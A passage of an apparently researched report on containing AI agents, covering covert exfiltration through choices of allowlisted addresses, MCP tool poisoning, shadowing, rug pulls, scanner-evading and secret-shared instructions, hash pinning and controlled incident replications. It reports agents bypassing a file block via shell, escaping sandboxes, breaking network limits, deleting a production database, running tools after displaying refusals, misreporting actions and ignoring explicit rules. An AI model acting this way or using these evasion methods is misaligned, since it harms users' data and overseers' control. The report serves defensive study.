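If an agent can choose among *k* approved addresses, each request can carry up to log₂ *k* bits. Over *n* requests, the limit is

*n* × log₂ *k* bits.

A hijacked agent can leak data through its choice of which approved address to contact. With 256 approved addresses, each request carries up to 8 bits, so the agent can send a 128-bit secret key in 16 requests. With 36 addresses, each request carries up to about 5.17 bits, and the key takes 25 requests. Neither an allowlist nor a scan of the contents would detect the theft, because every request goes to an approved address and contains no private text.

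Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, either by refusing the second request or by answering it from a stored copy. This helps against an attacker who uses 36 pages as letters and needs the agent to revisit them to repeat a letter. It makes little difference against an attacker with 256 addresses, because 16 requests to different addresses can still carry about 127.3 bits if the attacker can observe their order. If the attacker can't observe the order, 16 requests carry about 83 bits, but the attacker can make up the difference by using 30 requests instead.

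A rate limit reduces *n*. If the agent can make only three requests in a session, it can send at most about 24 bits by choosing among 256 addresses. That leaves 104 bits of the key unknown, far too many to guess. But a six-digit login code contains just under 20 bits, so three requests are enough to reveal it. An attacker who has planted an instruction in the agent's memory could also collect the full key over six sessions. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing requests with one another as well as limiting their number. In their tests, some injections had the agent split a key into four fragments, each of which could look like harmless technical data.

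### Fixed-format requests

The limit above counts only the choice of address, but most requests can carry data in other ways. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) lists many, including invisible characters, letters that look alike, and the size and timing of messages. The order of the fields in a structured message can also carry data. Eight fields have 40,320 possible orders, so their order can carry about 15.3 bits, almost twice the 8 bits carried by a choice among 256 addresses.

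With a fixed-format request, the model supplies only a few values and ordinary software builds the message. For example, an agent that needs a weather forecast could choose a city from a list of 100. The software would put the fields in a standard order, add nothing else, and pad the message to a standard length. The choice of city then carries at most about 6.6 bits of information. Sending requests at set times would remove most of what an attacker could learn from their timing, but would also slow the agent.

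A request that includes free text, such as a web search or an email, is much harder to restrict. The Project X agent could send its summary in a fixed template to a fixed recipient, but the summary must contain enough words to be useful, so most of the protection comes from fixing the recipient.

### What honest choices reveal

The links an agent opens can reveal private information even without an injected instruction to leak it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) placed a link to an attacker's site on web pages that agents were likely to visit while answering a user's question. The site offered further reading on several topics, and when the agent opened the one that matched its task, the site offered narrower topics. After an average of about 6.5 rounds per question, Liang and colleagues could reconstruct much of what the user had asked.

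The test covered four agents, each with three models, and used 500 questions from the StackExchange forums. About 94% of attempts produced a usable trail. For those, the reconstruction scored 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the concepts in the question and penalises wrong guesses. Four existing defences, including FIDES, changed the score by no more than 0.03. An ordinary injection that told the agents to send out private data succeeded in only 0.38% of cases. The models were good at refusing to leak data, but they had no reason to refuse to open a relevant page.

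These honest choices carry much less information than the formula allows. The attacker identified the agent's interest 93.8% of the time with four distinct topics, but only 50% with 16. If the errors fell evenly on the other topics, that is about 1.6 bits per request with four topics and 1.0 bits with 16, so the attacker learned less by offering more topics. A hijacked agent that deliberately spells out a key doesn't have this problem, because the injection specifies what each address means.

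Liang and colleagues propose that the agent fetch a set number of pages, selected without using any private information, and then choose among the local copies, where the attacker can't observe the choice. This reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.39, so it limited the leak but didn't end it. The agent also has to download pages it doesn't need.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a stricter version of the same idea, in which ChatGPT browses only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live browsing requests leave its network, so ChatGPT can't send data to an outside site through its choice of page. OpenAI launched the mode in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

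The mode also turns off features for which OpenAI can't give a strong guarantee. ChatGPT can't run its research and agent modes, download files for analysis, or let the code it writes use the network. It may not display images in ordinary replies. The copies of web pages can be out of date or missing, so a user who needs today's prices has to leave the mode, as does one who wants an agent to book a flight. OpenAI recommends the mode for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

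Willison (2026) welcomed the design because ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker can't get around them by manipulating the model. He also said the design implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes several limits of the feature. The mode doesn't stop prompt injections from reaching the model, so a stored web page or an uploaded file can still cause a false answer. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat, and an attacker might persuade them to do so. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft.

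Connected apps are probably the largest remaining gap in organisations that manage their own accounts. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app there, so administrators have to decide which actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that changes data unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Even a trusted app can be unsafe, since an agent that can post to a shared workspace might reveal data to a guest. Actions that only read data are less likely to send it out, but they give a hijacked agent more to steal.

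### Will more capable models get around these controls?

A control that stops today's agents may fail against agents that are better at finding weaknesses, and there is already some evidence of this. In the attack on Google's Antigravity, the tool blocked Gemini from opening a file of secret keys, but Gemini found that it could read the file with a shell command instead. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task. In 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation got past their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

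*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that such failures come from incomplete enforcement and don't show that containment is hopeless. In Antigravity, for instance, the rule covered the tool for opening files but not the shell. An advantage of rules outside the model over training is that people can read them and check the software against them. Also, if the enforcement is correct, removing a permission never makes a previously forbidden action possible, whereas retraining a model can make it worse at resisting some attacks.

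The reply is right about the cause, but a missed route is much easier to identify after an agent has used it. Developers have to find all these routes before the agent does, and a more capable agent will search for them faster and more thoroughly. The objection is therefore strong against complicated systems with many shared services.

Greater capability helps an agent less against a simple limit that covers every route out. If an agent can send only three fixed-format requests, at set times, each to one of 256 addresses, it can send at most about 24 bits, however intelligent it is. A more capable agent can use all of that allowance, but to send more, it needs a route that the developers missed or a flaw in the software that enforces the limit. Anthropic's experience suggests that such flaws are more likely in custom-built software. The widely used isolation software it relied on, including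 gVisor and the hypervisors, proved dependable, while the allowlist proxy it had built itself let files out.

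## Reviewing tool descriptions and changes to them

An egress allowlist does not stop a poisoned tool that the organisation has already approved. The agent may not have to call the tool, because the tool's description alone can steer the model. Organisations can defend against this by reviewing each description before an agent reads it, and again whenever it changes.

### How a description reaches the model

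Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains how a malicious MCP server can attack an agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools.

1. The user adds a server to the agent's settings, and the client, the part of the agent's software that talks to servers, connects to it.
2. The client asks the server for a list of its tools.
3. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The schema sets out the parameters that the tool accepts and often describes each one.
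4. The client copies this text into the model's context, where it stays for later turns.
5. The user makes a request, and the model chooses a tool.

Permission prompts usually appear after step 5, when the agent asks to run something, but a malicious tool description can influence the model from step 4. Trail of Bits wrote a description with an instruction to add a prefix to every shell command without mentioning it to the user. The prefix made the user's home folder readable and writable by everyone on the computer. The clients and models the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

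FIDES has no defence against malicious tool descriptions, because its planner must read the descriptions to choose tools, and FIDES treats them as trusted. If a description contains an instruction to send a file to an attacker, the resulting call counts as trusted and passes the check. Fixed plans have the same weakness, because the planner reads the descriptions before it writes the plan and may include the malicious call in it.

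Labelling the descriptions as untrusted would close this gap but leave the agent able to do very little. The context would be untrusted before the user typed anything, so FIDES would block every call that requires a trusted decision. Dongol found the same problem with a fence, a rule that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text. Because the agent reads descriptions first, it would lose those tools at the start of the session. Dongol also proved that withdrawing only the tools of the server that supplied the description isn't enough, because the text can still influence how the agent uses another server's tools. In practice, someone has to decide which descriptions the agent can trust.

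### Hidden instructions, shadowing and later changes

The security firm Invariant Labs disclosed tool poisoning in April 2025. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 31 kinds of attack on MCP systems, many of which work through tool descriptions.

The simplest attack hides a malicious instruction about how to use a tool in that tool's description. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, built a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a "sidenote". The tool's description told the model to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and pass it as the sidenote. An agent that obeyed would disclose the key when it used the tool to add numbers.

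In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. The employee in the Project X case might install a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to send all email to a relay address. The agent could then send the summary to the attacker through the company's own mail tool. Monitoring only the converter would not detect this, because the agent would never call it.

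An attacker can also wait until users have approved an accurate tool description and then replace it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The new description can contain a hidden instruction about the tool itself or one that changes how the agent uses another tool (shadowing).

Li and Gao tested shadowing in four popular applications in 2025. The attack worked in most pairings of three models with Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop sometimes refused, but in some cases it displayed a refusal and ran the tool anyway. All the applications except Cline hid the details of tool calls by default, so the user would see that an email had been sent but not who had received it. In related tests of hidden instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instructions even though its reasoning labelled them abnormal. Li and Gao ran each test only five times, so the results show that the attacks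 are possible but don't give reliable success rates.

### An attack in which every action is authorised

In June 2026, Microsoft described a scenario in which an attacker changes a tool's description after the tool has been approved. A finance team's agent helps analysts with supplier invoices. It can read the company's vendor records, use Outlook, and call an outside service that checks bank details. The team's service owner has approved that service, but nobody has done a separate security review.

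1. A developer updates the outside service. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now contains a hidden block of instructions. It tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud.
2. The platform loads the new description automatically. If the company has no rule requiring a new approval, the description takes effect at once.
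3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the invoices and sends the summary to the service as an extra parameter.
4. The service returns a normal-looking result and passes the summary to the attacker.

Most of the controls in the earlier sections would allow this. The agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions, and the request goes to a server that the company allowlisted when it added the tool. A permitted-flow policy could block the request, but only if someone had recorded that the service's operator isn't allowed to read the invoices and the policy applied even to trusted actions. The client could also reject any parameter that wasn't in the approved schema, which would force the attacker to fit the summary into an existing field.

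Microsoft says these techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. It doesn't name an affected organisation or give a count, so the scenario is evidence of how the attack works, not of how often it happens.

### A review procedure

Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool description as carefully as changes to a system prompt, because both can redirect the agent. An organisation could do this in six steps.

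1. Show the reviewer all the text that the model will receive.
2. Remove any text or fields that the model doesn't need in order to use the tool.
3. Compare the new version with the last approved one and show every difference.
4. Pin the approved version by recording its hash, and refuse any version with a different hash.
5. Keep a changed tool switched off until someone approves the new version.
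6. Restrict what the agent can do with its tools, in case the reviewer misses an attack.

Reviewing tool descriptions is hard because MCP doesn't require the approval screen to show the same text that the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) tested eight ways of delivering an attacker's text, including through tool names, schemas and error messages. All eight reached the model's context. Four got past a simple filter for suspicious phrases, and one used characters that are invisible on screen. The approval screen should therefore flag or reject invisible characters. It should also show the whole schema, since attackers can hide instructions in parameter descriptions and default values. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) lists "full schema poisoning"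 as a high-severity threat.

Removing unnecessary text from a tool's description can defeat an attack that the reviewer hasn't noticed. For example, a currency converter's description has to explain how to enter an amount and two currencies, but it doesn't need to mention email. An organisation could go further and replace the supplier's description with a short one of its own, but somebody has to write it, and the model may make more mistakes if the new description leaves out useful guidance.

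Pinning relies on a hash function *H*, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The client stores the fingerprint *h* = *H*(*D*) of the approved definition *D* and accepts a later definition *D*′ only if *H*(*D*′) = *h*. The hash should cover the name, the description and the entire schema, because an attacker can change any part it omits and still pass the check.

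The client must also link the hash to the right server. *ETDI* (2025) warns that an impostor can copy a tool's name, description and provider name, and proposes tool definitions whose origin the client can verify. Li and Gao found a related flaw in Cursor. When two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor ran the one first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other.

MCP doesn't enforce the fifth step. A server can notify the client that its tools have changed, but this only prompts the client to fetch the list again. In Rashidi's tests, changing a description after approval didn't trigger a new request for approval. Some changes also arrive without anyone deciding to update, because many users start local servers with the `npx` command, which downloads the newest version each time if the settings specify the latest one.

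Permission limits must cover more than the suspect tool. In a shadowing attack, the poisoned tool never runs, so removing its permissions does not stop the attack. Trail of Bits recommends switching off servers that the user doesn't need, which keeps their descriptions out of the context. An organisation could also run third-party tools in a separate agent that has no access to mail or private files.

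### What a matching hash doesn't show

Pinning only detects changes to a description, so it can't detect one that was already malicious when the reviewer approved it. Similarly, *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) points out that a checksum can verify that a software package is unaltered, but not that it is safe.

Weaknesses in registries, the public directories where users find MCP servers, make it easier for attackers to get users to install a malicious first version. In four registries, Li and Gao found 212 dead links to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 links relied on GitHub redirects from account names that their owners had given up. An attacker who registered one of these names could put a malicious server at the old address. Clients that had pinned the original description would reject the new one, but a new user's client would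 have nothing to compare it with.

Pinning also covers less of a remote tool than of a local one. A local server is a program on the user's computer, so the organisation can keep an exact copy, hash its code as well as its description, and test each update before installing it. The client may need only a web address to use a remote server, and the operator can change the server's code at any time. In Microsoft's scenario, the bank-details service could start selling the details that agents send it without changing a word of its approved description.

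A remote tool can also return malicious results even when its description hasn't changed. Li and Gao tested this with false error messages saying a required parameter was missing. These messages generally manipulated the agents more often than poisoned descriptions did. The agent therefore has to treat a pinned tool's results as untrusted, and the organisation has to limit the data the tool receives.

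OWASP, a community of security experts that publishes lists of common software risks, includes tool poisoning in its MCP Top 10. Krakauer and Schaad sorted the ten risks by where developers can best address them: five in the server, two in the infrastructure around it, and three in the protocol. Tool poisoning is one of the last three. Krakauer and Schaad have low confidence in the available controls for it because one server has no access to the descriptions that other servers add to the same context.

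Their rating covers only what a server's developer can do, and pinning takes place in the client, so the rating doesn't show that pinning is ineffective. They also checked their scheme against just one company's file-transfer server. Developers there had tried to tag content with its source so that the agent could separate data from instructions. The attempt failed because MCP had no way to carry or recognise the tags. A company that wants labels like those in FIDES would have to add them in its own client.

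### How often models obey poisoned descriptions

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MCPTox* benchmark from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each test, they added one poisoned description to a server's real tool list, gave the model an innocent request, and recorded its tool calls. An attack succeeded if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose. The table gives the average success rate for each kind of attack.

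| What the user requests | What the poisoned description makes the model do | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The function that the poisoned tool claims to offer, such as telling the time | Use a different tool to read a private key | 36.7% |
| Another task, such as creating a file | Read a private key first | 26.7% |
| Another task, such as sending an email | Change a detail of the call, such as the recipient | 46.7% |

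Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model usually ignored the instruction without identifying it as malicious. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox doesn't count this as a success because the attack is supposed to work through legitimate tools, so the success rates understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

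More capable models were often easier to manipulate. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Qwen3-8b, a small model, raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also copied attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, into tool descriptions, but these attacks almost never worked. The researchers think the texts failed because they didn't specify when to act, and because a model gives more weight to the newest text in its context. A model's resistance to instructions injected through emails and web pages may therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to poisoned tool descriptions.

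MCPTox, like Li and Gao, tested models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Leading models have since become much better at resisting injections in the content they read, so MCPTox attacks would probably succeed less often against them, but the older results can't show how much less often.

MCPTox also measures only whether the model requests the tool call, which a permission check or a sandbox might block in real use. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a study of twelve widely used toolkits for building agents, instead checks whether the tool ran and whether a separate server received the stolen data, which is closer to measuring a completed theft. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even a fully reproducible test of MCP security can report an outcome that depends partly on how the researchers labelled the case. Checking the server helps with this problem because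 data arriving there is evidence of a leak however the case was labelled.

### Attacks designed to get past scanners

An automated scanner can check far more descriptions than a person can, but attackers can test their descriptions against scanners. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this testing. One model repeatedly rewrote a poisoned description, using feedback from a second model that judged whether the text looked malicious and a third that showed whether the attack worked.

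Li, Wang and colleagues compared the results with MCPTox's handwritten attacks across 12 model settings. Against GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 84.2%. Two scanners also caught far fewer of the rewritten descriptions. These are the detection rates in the o1-mini setting:

| Scanner | Handwritten descriptions detected | Rewritten descriptions detected |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Infra-Guard | 17.2% | 1.0% |
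| Oracle | 77.4% | 31.4% |

Detection feedback from Qwen3-8b, a fairly weak stand-in for other scanners, was enough to produce text that got past them. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scanners built on stronger models catch more of the attacks. An attacker could then use a stronger model for feedback, though making the text less suspicious might also make it less effective.

Attackers can also divide an instruction among several descriptions so that none of them contains it. *ShareLock* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with Shamir's threshold scheme, which splits a secret number into shares. A long enough number can encode an instruction. If the secret is 7, the attacker chooses a line that meets the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and puts one point from the line in each description, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and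 reveal the 7, but one point alone is consistent with every possible secret. To require *t* shares instead of two, the attacker uses a curve of degree *t* − 1. In practice, the scheme uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders.

The shares do nothing until the model combines them, so the attacker adds a trigger when the server updates. Liu, Han and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% across the models they tested, with four sets of tools and two MCP clients. Their attack was also harder to detect from tool descriptions than single-tool attacks.

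A reviewer can't recover the instruction by reading one description, but the shares still have to appear in the text. Removing unexplained numbers and codes would stop the attack if fewer than *t* shares remained. Pinning should also expose the trigger if it arrives as a change to a description, but the reviewer would need to examine all the server's tools together, because the change might look harmless on its own.

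### How common poisoned descriptions are

Li and Gao collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. They scanned the tool descriptions from four of the registries, which together listed 52,539 servers, and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions.

| Registry | Servers with suspicious descriptions |
|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6 |
| MCP Market | 2 |
| MCP Store | 9 |
| Pulse MCP | 1 |

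Four of the six on mcp.so were demonstrations of attacks. The other two contained instructions for the model to call another tool by name, which could cause the wrong tool to run if two servers had tools with the same name. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, and Li and Gao don't report that any of the 18 harmed a user.

The survey probably missed some attacks. Its scanner looked for phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that draw a model's attention, so a carefully worded description would pass. It couldn't extract the tools from every server, and a single scan can't detect a description that changes after users approve it. The survey suggests that obvious poisoning was rare in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure the rate of all poisoning, and the registries have had well over a year to change since then.

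Scans for ordinary software flaws produce much larger numbers. In November 2026, Zha, Li and colleagues (*Agent Smith in Action*, 2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They checked 150 of these by hand and confirmed 124, or about 83%. They assumed that the servers were not malicious but might contain mistakes an attacker could exploit, so their figures don't measure poisoned descriptions.

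About 31% of the reports involved several tools on one server. For example, an attacker might use one tool to save a forbidden command in a script and another to run it, as a hijacked coding agent can. Pinning would leave this flaw in place, since the attack doesn't depend on a tool changing. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also distinguishes software flaws from tool poisoning but traces both to poor checks on data passing through tools. An attacker could combine them by using a poisoned description to send malicious input to a flawed tool.

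### Why most alerts may be false

When poisoned descriptions are rare, even an accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 servers have poisoned descriptions, and a scanner detects 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless servers. It will flag 9 poisoned servers and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alerts will be real. It will also miss one poisoned server.

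In general, if a fraction *p* of servers are poisoned, the scanner detects a fraction *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then

share of alerts that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be real. If attackers used rewritten descriptions and the scanner caught only 31% of them, as Oracle did in the MCP-ITP test, about 1.5% of alerts would be real at the original 2% false-alarm rate, and the scanner would miss seven of the ten poisoned servers.

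Showing that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low enough requires a large test. Rashidi's simple filter flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions, but a filter with a false-alarm rate as high as 11% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.09% would require a scanner to flag none of about 3,300 harmless descriptions.

A scanner can still be useful even if most of its alerts are false, because checking 209 servers is much less work than checking 10,000. But the reviewer still has to find the nine poisoned servers among about 200 harmless ones, and may become less careful after a long run of false alarms.

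### Whether human review works

None of these studies measures how well people detect poisoned descriptions, or compares incident rates with and without review. Rashidi tested which characters appear on an approval screen, but didn't have anyone read it. MCPTox and MCP-ITP tested models and automated scanners.

Trail of Bits doubts that human approval gives much protection, because people often use AI for tasks they don't fully understand and may not recognise a harmful command. This objection applies more to ordinary users than to a security team reviewing each tool. Pinning should make review easier, since every alert corresponds to a real change and the reviewer can see exactly which words are new. But if suppliers often make harmless edits, reviewers may start approving changes without reading them, as Claude Code users seem to have done with permission prompts.

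## What controlled experiments show about these controls

A controlled experiment compares how often harm follows when the same model faces the same task and attack with and without one control. If nothing else changes, any difference beyond chance comes from the control. In one such experiment, reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent running MiMo-v2.5 when CaMeL's policy checks were off, and none succeeded when they were on.

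### From attempts to incidents

An experiment of this kind measures a control's effect per attempted attack. If a control cuts the chance of success from *s*₀ to *s*₁, an organisation that faces *A* attempts a year can expect *A* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) fewer successful attacks. For example, cutting the chance from 20% to 2% would prevent about nine successful attacks a year at an organisation that faces 50 attempts, but none at one that faces no attempts. The experimenter chooses *A*, usually one attack per run, so the experiment doesn't measure how many attempts real agents face.

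The experimenter also chooses the mix of attacks, which affects the measured reduction. A control might stop every attack of type 1 and none of type 2, when both types would otherwise succeed equally often. It would then remove 90% of the successes in a benchmark with 90 attacks of type 1 and 10 of type 2, but only 10% if real attackers used the opposite mix. An experiment also holds the mix and the agent's tasks fixed, whereas in deployment attackers can change the mix in response to the control, and a company that trusts its new sandbox may give the agent more to do inside it.

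### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds public incidents

Most benchmarks use attacks that researchers invented, but *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) starts from news stories and company reports. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find reports of incidents, rebuild the incidents offline and check the result.

In six rounds of web searches, the team found 253 incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. It checked them against primary sources, which led it to correct 76 records and contradicted two. One headline had blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished television season, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed people. The team then dropped unverified cases and cases where the agent's action didn't cause the harm, which left 199 incidents. It sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, chose the one or two best-documented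 incidents from each class, and added others, which gave 108 replications of 96 incidents.

Each replication tests a claim about what caused an incident. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the replication, a user asks the agent to fix a search function. The project's tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. A second copy is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. The researchers call this copy a matched control, but this report calls it a comparison copy to avoid confusion with containment controls.

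If *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard that the report blames, the effect of the hazard on a given model is

*τ* = Pr[*h* | *H* present] − Pr[*h* | *H* removed].

Before testing a model, ROGUE-AI runs a script that behaves recklessly. The script must cause harm in the rebuilt incident and never in the comparison copy. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the files, accounts and messages for harm, because agents often misreport what they did.

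### Which causes held up

The study used agents built on five models: two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard ended in the reported harm, compared with at most 1% of sessions without it. In the Replit case, the models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 comparison sessions. One of the GPT-5.6 models never wiped them in 60 repeats.

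| Cause blamed in the report | Replications | Sessions with harm (range across the five models) |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious or altered tool or package | 13 | 49–73% |
| Authority to act without a check or limit | 19 | 29–44% |
| The agent going beyond its task | 9 | 21–45% |
| Acting on the wrong file, account or amount | 10 | 17–21% |
| Instructions in untrusted content, including prompt injection | 43 | 0–28% |
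| Ignoring an explicit rule | 8 | 0–30% |

Wang and colleagues report that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, including a second phase. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57 replications (53%), and the difference from the comparison copy was statistically significant in 32. Of the other 51, older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 with the set-up unchanged. Another 16 reproduced it after the team changed the replication, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. The remaining 12 never reproduced it, mostly because the reports don't describe what led the agent to the harmful step.

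Rebuilding the incidents adds uncertainty. A different AI model rebuilt 11 of them without seeing the originals, and only six of the new versions matched the originals on whether the hazard caused harm. In seven of the 108 replications, no comparison copy passed the check that only the hazard had changed.

The averages don't estimate how often agents fail in use either. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explain only 2%, so the averages depend heavily on which incidents the team chose. The team took a few from each class, which gave rare kinds of incident more weight than common ones.

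### Accidents and attacks

Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm in real use. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products were prompt injections.

Some of this contrast probably arises because some incidents are easier to detect than others. The owner of a deleted database finds out quickly, while a theft by prompt injection can look like an ordinary authorised call in the log. Still, the contrast suggests that tests built only from prompt injections miss a lot of the harm agents do.

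In the replications, too, every model caused more harm without an attacker than with untrusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions without an attacker and in none of its 138 sessions with untrusted instructions. Twelve replications of published injection exploits, such as EchoLeak, led to harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. But when malicious tools and packages are included, attacks caused more harm than accidents for three of the five models.

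In a typical accident, the task called for the harmful step and the agent never recognised the hazard. On replications where the models otherwise nearly always failed, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, shown after each tool output, cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% of sessions for the other models. A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83% or more. A warning isn't a containment control, though, because the model can ignore it.

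Rules in a prompt have the same weakness. The team also recreated the first step of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In that step, agents with impossible tasks began asking one another for help on a message board. In one version of the experiment, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, but 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key for their task posted on the board.

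### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

The team ran 62 of the replications with defences taken from the original report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of these, it also wrote an adapted version that caused the same harm in a form the defence might miss. The table gives total sessions across all five models.

| Kind of defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adapted version |
|---|---|---|
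| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (3.6%) | 98 of 352 (27.8%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (4.8%) |

The checks on tools failed most often when they relied on the form of an action. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, so the adapted test requested the balances as an attached file. Another blocked web paths that a site had marked as off limits, and the adapted test put the data at a path the site's owner had forgotten to list. Nobody attacked the agent in the second test, so a rule like this can miss an accident in a new form as easily as an attack.

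These totals don't rank the defences fairly, because each row covers different incidents and mixes accidents with attacks. Some of the replications caused no harm even without a defence, which makes a low figure easy to achieve. The zero for user approval is the least realistic, because the simulated user approved only what the task required, whereas real Claude Code users approved about 93% of requests. Each model ran only 27 sessions with approval, three for each of about nine set-ups. One of the GPT-5.6 models finished only 7 of its 27 tasks with approval on, though the other four models finished most of theirs.

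The best evidence for a single control is for pinning, in which the software checks a hash of the tool's description at every call. In a replication of an MCP tool that changed after the user approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 with pinning. With so few sessions, the true rate with pinning could still be as high as about 17%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

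### Judging past attacks without rerunning them

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also starts from real cases, but reaches its conclusions by analysis. It describes eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, Devin and Claude Code, identifies the security principles each attack violated, and argues that following those principles could have prevented the attacks. Its table lists a failure of secure information flow in all eleven attacks, of least privilege in six, and of complete mediation in three.

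The argument is sound for some controls. If Claude Code had been unable to look up outside domain names, the attack that hid keys in a `ping` command could not have sent them out. But the developers would have needed to write that rule before they knew about the attack, and a hijacked agent might then have tried a different command. The paper doesn't rerun any of the attacks to test this. In ROGUE-AI, checks on tools stopped most of the original incidents, roughly as a retrospective analysis would predict, but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones.

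The analysis also covers only attacks that worked, eleven in all, so it can't show how often a system violates the same principles without harm, or follows them and is attacked anyway. A principle that fits every case also does little to explain any one of them. Deciding which principles an attack violated takes judgement too. For SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the paper's text lists least privilege among the violated principles, but its table doesn't.

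A rerun of an incident can also be wrong, because it tests a reconstruction. But it can produce a result the researchers didn't expect, and running a second copy without the suspected cause shows whether that cause was necessary.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Researchers have tested most defences only against fixed attacks written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that such tests can overstate how well a defence works. The study attacked 12 published defences using programs that generated attack texts, scored how well they worked, and modified the best ones. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. Against most of the 12, over 90% of attempts succeeded, although the developers had usually reported success rates near zero.

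One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each piece of untrusted text to keep the model on task. Repeating the request did nothing against the successful attacks, which presented the malicious action as a step the task required.

The 12 defenses the study tested were prompts, specially trained models, filters, and detectors that relied on a secret test. Two of them dealt only with users trying to obtain harmful content. The study is strong evidence against relying on the model or a filter, but it did not test any enforced control, such as a sandbox, an allowlist or a system like CaMeL.

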